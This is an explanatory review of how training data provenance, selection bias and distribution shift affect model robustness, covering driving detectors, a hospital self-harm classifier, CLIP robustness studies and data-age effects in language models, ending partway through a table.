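# Training data provenance and model robustness to distribution shift

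## What data provenance, distribution shift and robustness mean

A machine-learning model often becomes less accurate when people use it under conditions unlike those in which its training examples arose. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, measured this with a detector that locates cars in three dimensions from laser scans. They trained it on KITTI, a dataset of drives around Karlsruhe in daylight and clear weather. For nearby, unobstructed cars in other KITTI scenes, the detector's average precision (a score that falls with missed cars and false alarms) was 82.5%. It was 11.9% on scenes that the self-driving company Waymo had collected in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, where a detector trained on Waymo's own scenes scored 85.3%. The main cause was the difference in car size. The best-selling car was a four-metre Volkswagen in Germany and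 a five-metre Ford pickup in the United States, and a correction that used only average car sizes raised the score by 41.4 points.

The scans' origin in Karlsruhe is part of the dataset's *provenance*. The difference between German and American scenes is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the probability distributions of the training data and the data a model is used on. *Robustness* is how well a model keeps its performance under a specified distribution shift, and the Karlsruhe detector was not very robust on Waymo's roads.

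### The parts of provenance

Data provenance covers where data came from, who or what produced them, how people selected and labelled them, and what happened to them before training. These parts are worth keeping separate because any of them can change while the others stay the same. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an Australian hospital system for which all of these parts are on record. The software reads the short notes nurses type when a patient reaches an emergency department and flags those that describe self-harm.

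The training notes came from the Royal Melbourne Hospital, a large city hospital, and date from 2012 to 2017. The selection rule included patients aged nine and over. Some selection also happened without a written rule, because the hospital sees few children when a nearby children's hospital has its own emergency department. Trained researchers and suicide-prevention experts labelled each note, and they counted a note as negative if it mentioned only past self-harm. Processing put the text into lower case, expanded shorthand and corrected spelling using a dictionary of 43,909 known errors. Custody, the chain of people and organisations that held the data before training, ran from the hospital's information system to annotators at Orygen, a youth mental health organisation.

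A different decision at any of these points would have produced a different dataset from the same patients. If the annotators had counted past self-harm as positive, the model would have learned a different task. When the researchers skipped the text processing and retrained on the raw notes, the model's cross-validation score dropped from 0.85 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. People most often describe provenance with a phrase like "data from the Royal Melbourne Hospital", which leaves out these decisions.

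### Covariate, label and concept shift

Here, x is the input to a model (a scan, a note, a photograph) and y is the outcome or label the model should predict. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of x and y. It can be factored as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the input. The standard types of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

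In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The pictures look different, but the rule that connects a picture to its correct label stays the same.

In *label shift*, also known as prior shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, influenza is more common in winter, but a person who has it shows the same symptoms in any month. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for detecting shifts in health data, also uses seasonal disease as an example of label shift.

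In *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes. For example, a new treatment might alter the course of a disease, so that patients with the same test results as last year's patients now recover. The strict definition also requires P(x) to stay fixed.

Label shift also changes P(y|x), as the table of shift types in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. A cough in January is better evidence of influenza than a cough in July, even though influenza causes the same cough in both months. A model that reports probabilities will therefore be wrong in the new season unless somebody corrects it. Most writers use "label shift" to mean that the classes stay fixed while their frequencies vary, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates it with the arrival of a class that was absent from training.

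Real shifts seldom fit a single type. The taxonomy that *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls popular has a category, "other shift", for whatever the named types leave out. Rozova and colleagues also ran their system at a regional hospital about 150 km from Melbourne, where self-harm made up 1.7% of arrivals, against 1.4% in the city, and the notes were about twice as long. Self-harm there more often involved swallowing medication, so P(x|y) had changed as well. Each hospital's data form a *domain*, a group of data that share a source, style or collection condition. The shift between these two domains does not fit any one of the three definitions.

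### Why robustness needs a named shift

No model can be robust to every shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) argues this using a yes-or-no task and a second setting where the probabilities of the two answers are swapped for every input. A model that is right 95% of the time in the first setting will be right 5% of the time in the second, though only the distribution has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* concludes more generally that robustness to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels is impossible. Theoretical guarantees reflect this limit. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), like the earlier theory it builds on, bounds a model's error after a shift using its error before the shift and a measure of the shift, so the bound is uninformative without a figure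 for the shift's size.

A claim of robustness has to specify the shift, because a model may handle some shifts better than others. The self-harm detector, for example, scored 0.84 on held-back notes from the original hospital and period. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many cases a model finds and how many of its alarms are right.) It scored 0.84 again at the same hospital over the next four years, which included the pandemic, but 0.78 at the regional hospital 150 km away.

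Describing a shift by place name may still be too vague. Wang and colleagues found that the Karlsruhe detector's score varied widely across American datasets, from 11.9% on Waymo's scenes to 27.7% on scenes from Miami and Pittsburgh and 51.8% on scenes from Palo Alto. Waymo's score was much lower than Palo Alto's even though some of its scenes come from neighbouring Mountain View. The datasets also differ in laser scanner, weather and time of day, and the label "Germany to America" doesn't separate these differences from location.

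A claim of robustness must also specify a performance measure. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, describes a model that its developers tested on a new group of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, barely changed, going from 85% to 86%. Its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%. Whether the model is robust depends on whether its users care more about missed cases or false alarms. Some researchers prefer a relative measure, *effective robustness*, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary test data would predict.

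### How selection shapes the training data

*Selection bias* is a systematic difference between the cases in a dataset and the population of interest. It can arise without any mistake. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of patients who drop out of a study before their outcome is known and people who volunteer for a research database. The paper's formal treatment follows Zadrozny, who introduced the problem to machine learning by giving each case a variable that records whether it was selected. The probability of selection may depend on x, on y, on both, or on neither.

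Bayes' rule turns this into a formula for the training distribution:

p_train(x, y) = p(x, y) · P(selected | x, y) / P(selected)

Here p(x, y) is the distribution in the population, P(selected | x, y) is the chance that a case with input x and outcome y enters the dataset, and P(selected) is the overall chance of entering. If every case has the same chance, the fraction equals 1 and the training data match the population. Otherwise the dataset over-represents cases that were more likely to be selected.

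What a model usually needs to learn is P(y|x), and the same rule shows what selection does to it:

P_train(y | x) = P(y | x) · P(selected | x, y) / P(selected | x)

When selection depends on x alone, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and P(y|x) is unchanged. A model trained on data from a hospital that scans mostly older patients can still learn the right relation between scan and disease, provided that age is part of x and affects selection in no other way. When selection also depends on y, the fraction is no longer 1 and the relation changes. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2014 that, under standard assumptions, the selected data give the true P(y|x) if and only if selection is independent of y once x is known. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) restates this result.

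Suppose that 10% of patients with identical scans are ill, and that a clinic records 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, perhaps because the ill come back for treatment. Of every 100 such patients, the clinic records 9 who are ill and 27 who are healthy, so 25% of the recorded patients are ill. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that, in general, selection by outcome multiplies the odds of the outcome by the ratio of the two recording rates. Here the ratio is 3, so the odds of illness rise from 1:9 to 1:3.

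A model that fits this database perfectly will give each of these patients a 25% risk, two and a half times the true figure. Testing it on held-back records will not reveal the error, because the same recording habits shaped those records. If neither of the two rates depends on what the scan shows, the change from database to population is a label shift, which means that illness looks the same in both and only its frequency differs.

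The distortion can be reversed when the selection rates are known. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyses the usual remedy, which weights each record by P(selected)/P(selected | x, y). In the clinic, each ill patient gets a weight of 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 and each healthy one 0.36/0.3 = 1.2, which returns the weighted share of ill patients to 10%. The rates cannot be worked out from the database alone, because a clinic that recorded everybody, in a population where 25% of such patients were ill, would hold records with the same proportions. Telling the two clinics apart takes outside knowledge, either about how the clinic gathered its records or about the population. The remedy also requires every kind of case to have had some chance of being selected, because weighting cannot restore a group that the dataset leaves out altogether.

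Selection on x alone is easier to correct, because researchers can estimate the selection rates by comparing the dataset with an unlabelled sample of the population. But it can still harm performance. Chauhan and colleagues, who focused on this case, used synthetic and semi-synthetic data and found large gaps in performance between the kinds of patients who had been selected and the kinds who had not. Even if selection leaves P(y|x) unchanged, that helps little when the model has few examples to learn it from. According to *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, models trained to predict sudden kidney injury from the records of 703,782 US veterans, 93.6% of them men, did worse in women. The scarcity of female patients is the obvious explanation, though veterans differ from other patients in more than sex.

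### Safety-critical systems and the operational design domain

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, the environment or property. Its examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes and radiation therapy machines. Risk depends on how severe a harm is as well as how often it occurs, so an average over all errors can mislead. *NeuroPlast* describes a skin-cancer classifier trained on images from Vienna and tested on images from Barcelona. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from an already poor 45.2% to 18.6%.

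Engineers build a conventional component from a written specification of what it must do. The National Academies observe that for a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples. A gap in the data is therefore a gap in the specification, and it may be unintended.

Safety engineers limit their claims to an *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work safely. An ODD might specify the heaviest rain, the strongest wind or the types of road. Engineers give no assurance of safety outside it. Hodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure using the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The detector may fail on a Chinese sign, which lies outside the ODD. It may also fail on a rare European sign, which lies inside the ODD but appears in only a handful of training images. The second failure is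 due to poor *coverage*, the extent to which a dataset contains examples of the conditions in the ODD.

These terms do not yet have settled definitions. The National Academies' summary uses "operational domain" for the domain that the training data cover. This makes the rare European sign hard to describe, because the conditions the system is meant to handle and the conditions its data cover become the same by definition. In aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the European regulator's developing guidelines depend on an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for its learned part, but do not tell developers how to define either. Keeping the ODD separate from the training data lets developers check whether the two match.

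### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about how the origin of data affects robustness. Some think a dataset's source largely determines how well a model trained on it will perform elsewhere. Others reply that origin matters only through the content it supplies, so one could inspect the content and ignore the source. There is also evidence that models learn to recognise the source itself. This becomes a hazard under *provenance shift*, a change between training and use in how often each outcome occurs within each source. If different training methods can produce both robust and fragile models from the same data, origin cannot fully explain robustness.

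The other dispute is about whether good records of a dataset help to show that a model is safe. Dataset documentation is a structured written account of a dataset's purpose, sources, collection, labelling, processing and limits. For KITTI, it could have recorded that the scenes were filmed around Karlsruhe, by day and in clear weather. A safety case is the structured argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it has to establish that the model performs well enough throughout its ODD. Some safety engineers treat good records as part of the evidence for that claim. A sceptic can answer that a detector trained on KITTI would still have scored 11.9% in America, even if the dataset's documentation had been complete and honest.

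## The case that the data source determines robustness

The computer scientist Ludwig Schmidt and his collaborators have made the most thorough experimental case that the source of training data matters for robustness. They argue that when one model handles a distribution shift better than another, the cause is usually the data each model learned from, and that architecture, training method and the number of examples matter much less. Most of their evidence concerns image classifiers, which researchers can retrain many times while changing one thing at a time.

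### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model may do better under a shift simply because it is better at the task in general. To separate general accuracy from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. They measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test set and on several shifted ones. One of these, ImageNetV2, was an attempt to collect the ordinary test set again by the same procedure. People do about equally well on both, but the models did worse on ImageNetV2.

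How much worse was predictable. For 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special measures for robustness, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues fitted a line through these models and used it as a baseline, β. For any ordinary accuracy, β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect of a standard model. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

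effective robustness(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

The line β was fitted after each accuracy a was converted to ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. In ordinary percentages, β is therefore a curve, and the drop it predicts depends on the model's accuracy.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models, which learned from 400 million web images and their captions, lose 6. If a standard model and a CLIP model both scored 75% on the ordinary test, the standard model would score 63% on ImageNetV2 and the CLIP model 69%. β(75%) is therefore 63%, so the standard model's effective robustness is zero and the CLIP model's is 69 − 63 = 6 points.

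High effective robustness does not guarantee high accuracy. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The first loses far less accuracy, but the second is still slightly more accurate under the shift.

### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from standard models in several ways, and Fang and colleagues investigated which of them explained its robustness. They considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution (which images it held), the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss is a training objective that rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption rather than to other images' captions. In testing, CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and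 choosing the closest.

They ruled out training set size based on earlier experiments. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second of it, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the same line. A network trained on Google's private collection of 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. This evidence is somewhat indirect. The subsets were all smaller than ImageNet, whereas CLIP's training set was over 300 times larger than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues thought size might start to matter once ordinary accuracy was close to its ceiling.

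To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written for 463,622 of them and called the result ImageNet-Captions. In 94% of cases the text contained the name of the photograph's class. They then trained the same image network on these photographs in two ways, once with captions, as in CLIP, and once with class labels alone. On most shifts the two kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Adding the text half of OpenAI's model, which had learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

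Fang and colleagues next removed the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that does produce robust CLIP models. They took a network that had learned from these photographs without any text and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) as an ordinary classifier, using the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although it had used very little of the language.

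The other two candidates, the test phrases and the contrastive loss, did not explain the robustness either. More than a hundred variations in the test phrases raised effective robustness only where they lowered accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. The remaining candidate was the training distribution, and models trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

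ImageNet-Captions and YFCC both come entirely from Flickr, so the website cannot explain why only one of them produces robust models. A likelier explanation is how the photographs were selected. ImageNet's makers chose photographs to fit a list of categories, whereas YFCC-15M includes photographs from a large Flickr collection if they have an English title or description. If the source determines robustness, then "source" has to include how people selected the data.

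### Six web sources and their mixtures

Two datasets give only limited support for a general claim. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used more, training separate CLIP models on images and captions from six sources: Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and two general collections of web images, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each set held between 5 and 15 million pairs. They tested the models on ImageNetV2 and three other shifted test sets: ImageNet-Sketch (sketches), ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints).

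No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock did best on sketches and Reddit on ObjectNet. Shutterstock, LAION and Conceptual Captions were well ahead of the others on renditions, while all six sources produced the same line on ImageNetV2. The carefully curated Wikipedia data did not reliably beat sources with minimal filtering.

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, adding data from the source that was weaker on a given shift made models less robust to that shift than training on the stronger source alone. They combined 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, keeping the total at 15 million, and the mixture's line lay between the lines of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

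They also derived this result mathematically for a simple case with two classes and a linear classifier. Each dataset has a direction θ, the direction in which its two classes differ. A classifier trained on the dataset points in that direction on average, with some random error that depends on the number of examples and the training algorithm. On a suitable scale, accuracy on the shifted test set is proportional to accuracy on the ordinary one, with

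slope = [cos(θ_shifted, θ_train) · s_shifted] / [cos(θ_ordinary, θ_train) · s_ordinary]

Each cosine measures how closely the training data's direction matches a test set's direction, and s is the test set's signal-to-noise ratio. On this scale, the number of examples and the algorithm multiply both accuracies by the same factor, so they cancel out of the slope. Mixing two datasets averages their directions, so the resulting slope falls between the two original slopes.

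The derivation explains why mixtures interpolate, but it is not independent evidence that training methods are unimportant, because it assumes that every method recovers the dataset's own direction on average. Real training methods may not satisfy this assumption, and some models trained on the same data differ in robustness.

Dilution is also a loss only when the mixture is compared with the best source for a known shift. A developer who expects both sketches and unusual viewpoints might reasonably accept a mixture that gives moderate robustness to each.

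### A challenge to the measure

Schmidt also co-wrote the main objection to these results, *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). Shi and colleagues point out that the "ordinary" test set in the formula is nearly always ImageNet's, which matches the training data of models trained on ImageNet but not of those trained on YFCC. A YFCC model's ordinary accuracy is therefore low for its general ability, so β predicts too low an accuracy under distribution shift and the model appears robust. When they used a test set drawn from YFCC instead, the result reversed and the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

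Their remedy is a baseline that predicts shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies. With this baseline, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 2.59 points to 0.77 for YFCC models and from 5.96 to 0.00 for LAION models. The baseline also worked on models that were not used to fit it, so its success was not just the closer fit that an extra variable always gives. For one group of LAION models, the average prediction error fell from 22.59 points to 2.63. Some robustness remained, since the same group still beat the new baseline by 7.49 points on renditions.

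On Shi and colleagues' account, the data source still matters for accuracy under shift, because the training data determine how well a model does on each ordinary test set, and its shifted accuracy follows from those scores. But their work undermines the stronger claim that web data provide some further robustness on top of this. Their correction requires knowing the training distribution of every model in the comparison, which limits its use in practice.

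### The age of the data

The time of collection is part of provenance too, and it matters most for language models, because they learn from old text and then have to handle new text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, made four versions of a standard web dataset, with text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They first pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, which means they trained it to predict text. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples from one year at a time and tested them on every year, using five tasks based on news, Twitter posts and scientific papers.

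Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test data. A year's gap between the fine-tuning data and the test data lowered scores more, by 2.8 points. But all four models received the same fine-tuning examples, so recent fine-tuning examples had not cancelled the effect of old pretraining text. Scores fell more steeply when the test data were newer than the pretraining data than when they were older.

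Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same pattern with a cleaner design. They pretrained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each single year of three web datasets, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so they measured the excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the prediction error of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. Subtracting L(t, t) adjusts for how hard text from year t is to predict. In all three datasets, the excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it grew faster when the model was trained on earlier text and tested on later text than the other way around.

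Later training can weaken the effect. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) took models pretrained on text from different periods and gave them all the same further training on text from before 1999. The model whose pretraining matched the test period still did better than the average of the others, but by less than in an earlier study. The evidence on model size is mixed. Longpre and colleagues found almost no effect of pretraining age in a model with 20 million parameters, which suggests that larger models are more sensitive to it. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that larger Qwen models gave more up-to-date answers to questions whose answers had changed. It attributes this to the larger models having more training data and so probably more recent information, in which case the comparison did not isolate the effect of size.

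Differences between texts from different dates, like differences between texts from different websites, can have several causes. Thomas and colleagues found that the subject matter of all three datasets changed most sharply in 2017. That year Common Crawl, the web archive behind them, widened its coverage, and the number of websites in each dataset doubled or tripled. Some of the apparent change in the language of the web therefore comes from a change in how the data was selected.

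### Evidence from newer models

More recent work gives limited support to Fang and colleagues on the role of language. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and an image-only method called DINO on the same 10 million web images, using the same architecture. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. However, they trained a final classification layer on top of each network to get these scores, which may hide differences between sources. The original CLIP, trained on 400 million web images, and the original DINO, trained on 1.28 million images, each scored 10.6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. Because the test did not separate two such different training sets, it is weak evidence about sources. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, found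 similar parity with 2 billion images and models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they mainly tested answers to questions about images, not distribution shift.

Differences between sources persist in much larger datasets. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compared three web datasets of 1.4 billion image-caption pairs each, roughly a hundred times the size of those that Nguyen and colleagues used. Models trained on DataComp classified ImageNet photographs better than models trained on Re-LAION, an updated LAION, but were no better at matching images with captions. Models trained on the third dataset, DFN, did better than both on both tasks, over a narrower range of model sizes. These comparisons of error rates show that the source still affects performance, but not whether it affects effective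 robustness.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with identical architectures and different training sets. The models differed in which deliberate image alterations they withstood, such as changes of hue or masks over parts of the image. The model trained on two combined sources did best in every category. None of the models was trained on either of those sources alone, so the comparison cannot show whether combining them improved robustness, and the result does not necessarily contradict the finding that mixing dilutes it.

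The training data of the leading commercial models are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the controlled experiments on them. They can still check whether performance varies with the date of the test material. Thomas and colleagues found that it did for two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, though newer material was not always harder. The models predicted citations less accurately on newer scientific papers but answered questions more accurately on newer news articles.

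### What follows for choosing data

Someone who accepts this view should test each candidate source separately before combining any of them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing on several shifted test sets, because a source that does well on one may do badly on another. They then recommend drawing more of the training data from the better sources. They also found that averaging the outputs of models trained on separate sources gave nearly the same line as training one model on all the data, so a mixture can be previewed without training a new model on it. For language models, the results on data age suggest updating the pretraining data as well as the fine-tuning data.

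Collecting more data from the same source looks much less promising. On this view, more drives around Karlsruhe might raise the German score of the car detector trained there, and its American score by the amount that normally accompanies such a gain, but would not make the detector more robust. This is a prediction, because it extends results on photographs to laser scans.

Work on text gives a reason to be cautious about discarding weaker sources. Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time from a large mixed dataset and found that models trained on all or nearly all of it answered questions best. They measured accuracy rather than effective robustness, and each removal also made the dataset smaller. So a source could reduce effective robustness and still be worth including for the accuracy it adds.

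### Which property of a source matters

This view does not explain which property of a data source makes a model robust. Fang and colleagues say CLIP is robust because its training distribution is "more diverse", but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity by itself. Nguyen and colleagues found that sampling at random from every source, the obvious way to add diversity, did not produce a better dataset.

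Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tried to find which property of pretraining data makes fine-tuned models robust. They pretrained models on altered versions of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. They then fine-tuned the models to identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and tested them on cameras at new locations. The number of pretraining images mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave almost no benefit, while 25,000 gave a clear one. ImageNet and iNaturalist worked about equally well at the same size. Pretraining on 600 categories of inanimate objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on 400 categories of animals, and greater variety within each category made no difference. Computer-generated fractal patterns helped less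 than photographs, so the kind of image mattered somewhat.

These results seem to contradict the claim that size is unimportant, but the settings differ. CLIP classified ImageNet photographs without any training on ImageNet, while Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 129,000 wildlife pictures. Still, a developer who plans to fine-tune has some reason to think that the choice between two collections of photographs matters less than their size.

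Another possible explanation is that some data sources lead models to rely less on image backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports this for CLIP models trained on curated data such as DataComp when they classify objects, but it compared existing models, which can differ in other ways as well. A simpler possibility is that models trained on some web collections are good at sketches because those collections contain sketches.

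## The case that robustness reflects what the training data contained

Researchers built test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch to differ from ImageNet's photographs, but these test sets may still resemble some of the several hundred million images gathered from the web. Web-trained models may therefore look robust because their training data already included the supposedly unfamiliar conditions. On this view, the source of the training data affects robustness only through what the data contains.

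Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. In *sample contamination*, the training data include copies or near-copies of test items. In *domain contamination*, they include other items from the same domain, such as sketches of different objects in a similar style.

### Removing near-copies

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, contained near-duplicates of test images. The researchers measured the similarity of two images by comparing the numerical descriptions that an existing CLIP model produces for them. By this measure, 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, and only 0.04% had one in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified about 35% of the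 sketches that had no close counterpart in its training data and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

That correlation does not settle much, because typical sketches may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web. A stronger test is to remove the similar images and train again. For each test image t, the researchers found its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet, s_ImageNet(t). They then deleted every web image x for which

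s(t, x) > s_ImageNet(t)

The researchers started from LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of the LAION collection, and added ImageNet to it. In the final dataset, the web data were no closer to any test image than ImageNet was.

Deleting 8.3 million near-copies from the 201 million training images lowered the web-trained model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would score about 14%. The near-copies therefore accounted for roughly 5 points of the web-trained model's original 36-point lead.

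This is good evidence against sample contamination as the main explanation, but it is little evidence for or against domain contamination. If a test image showed a sketched dog, the rule removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and other animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed this out. They did not try to remove every sketch because they saw no clear way to define the domain, such as whether a photograph of a tattoo should count.

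### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes natural images from renditions by their texture. A *natural* image, such as a photograph, keeps the fine texture of its subject. A *rendition*, such as a sketch, painting or piece of clip art, simplifies or flattens that texture. Collages, images that are mostly text, and other unclear cases count as ambiguous.

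They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand and used 13,000 of them to train domain classifiers, which sort images by style. They set the thresholds so strictly that, in a validation sample, 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural, and 98% of those accepted as renditions were renditions. As a result, the classifier for natural images accepted only about 41% of natural images. They then applied the classifiers to all of LAION-200M to build two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

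They also gave the first figures for how common renditions were in the datasets at issue:

| Dataset | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M without near-copies of test images | 6.4% | 11.8% |

The last row shows the dataset from the 2023 experiment after near-copies of items in all six test sets were removed. The dataset still contained most of its renditions.

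The researchers then trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural and another on 57 million random images from LAION-200M. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, several of which mixed styles. On renditions, the LAION-Natural model scored 17.8% and the model trained on random images scored 39.6%. On natural images, the LAION-Natural model scored slightly higher, at 39.7% against 37.0%. The relative loss on renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which is some reason to expect it in larger models too.

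LAION-Natural lacks the ambiguous images as well as the renditions, so this comparison alone can't show which absence lowered accuracy. But replacing 13 million of its images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8%, so renditions alone were enough to make up the loss. The original drop may understate the effect of removing renditions, because LAION-Natural may still contain some. In a separate test sample, only 95% of the images accepted as natural were natural.

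The models did learn something about renditions from natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget certain styles rather than retrain one from scratch. They trained it to make its internal representations of images from DomainNet, a dataset of objects in several styles, hard to tell from its representations of random noise, while continuing its ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images. Its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that received only the ordinary training.

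This is weaker evidence than the LAION-Natural experiment. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%, a smaller drop than we would expect if the model had forgotten sketches as a style. The procedure may mostly have made the model worse at classifying DomainNet's own images.

### What the two-test baseline takes into account

Shi and colleagues found that the average effective robustness of LAION models disappeared once the baseline included accuracy on LAION as well as ImageNet. Domain contamination is one possible explanation. Their LAION test set consists of images held out from LAION and labelled by matching captions to class names. If its share of renditions is similar to LAION-200M's, a model's score on it already partly reflects training on renditions.

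The correction had the largest effect where this explanation would predict. Across 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, the test set of renditions, while ImageNet and LAION accuracy together explained 98%. On ImageNetV2, which consists of photographs, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 99%.

Shi and colleagues did not measure the styles in their data. They assumed that ImageNet and LAION are closer to each other than either is to a set of sketches, but the later count of renditions makes that assumption doubtful. They did list as a limitation that test sets meant to be unfamiliar may not be unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale data.

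### When a variety of styles helps

Training data can also include some styles but lack others. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) examines this case with CLIP models trained on photographs and selected styles from DomainNet. The training sets were similar in size, and every model was tested on the same sketches.

| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
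|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes that were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

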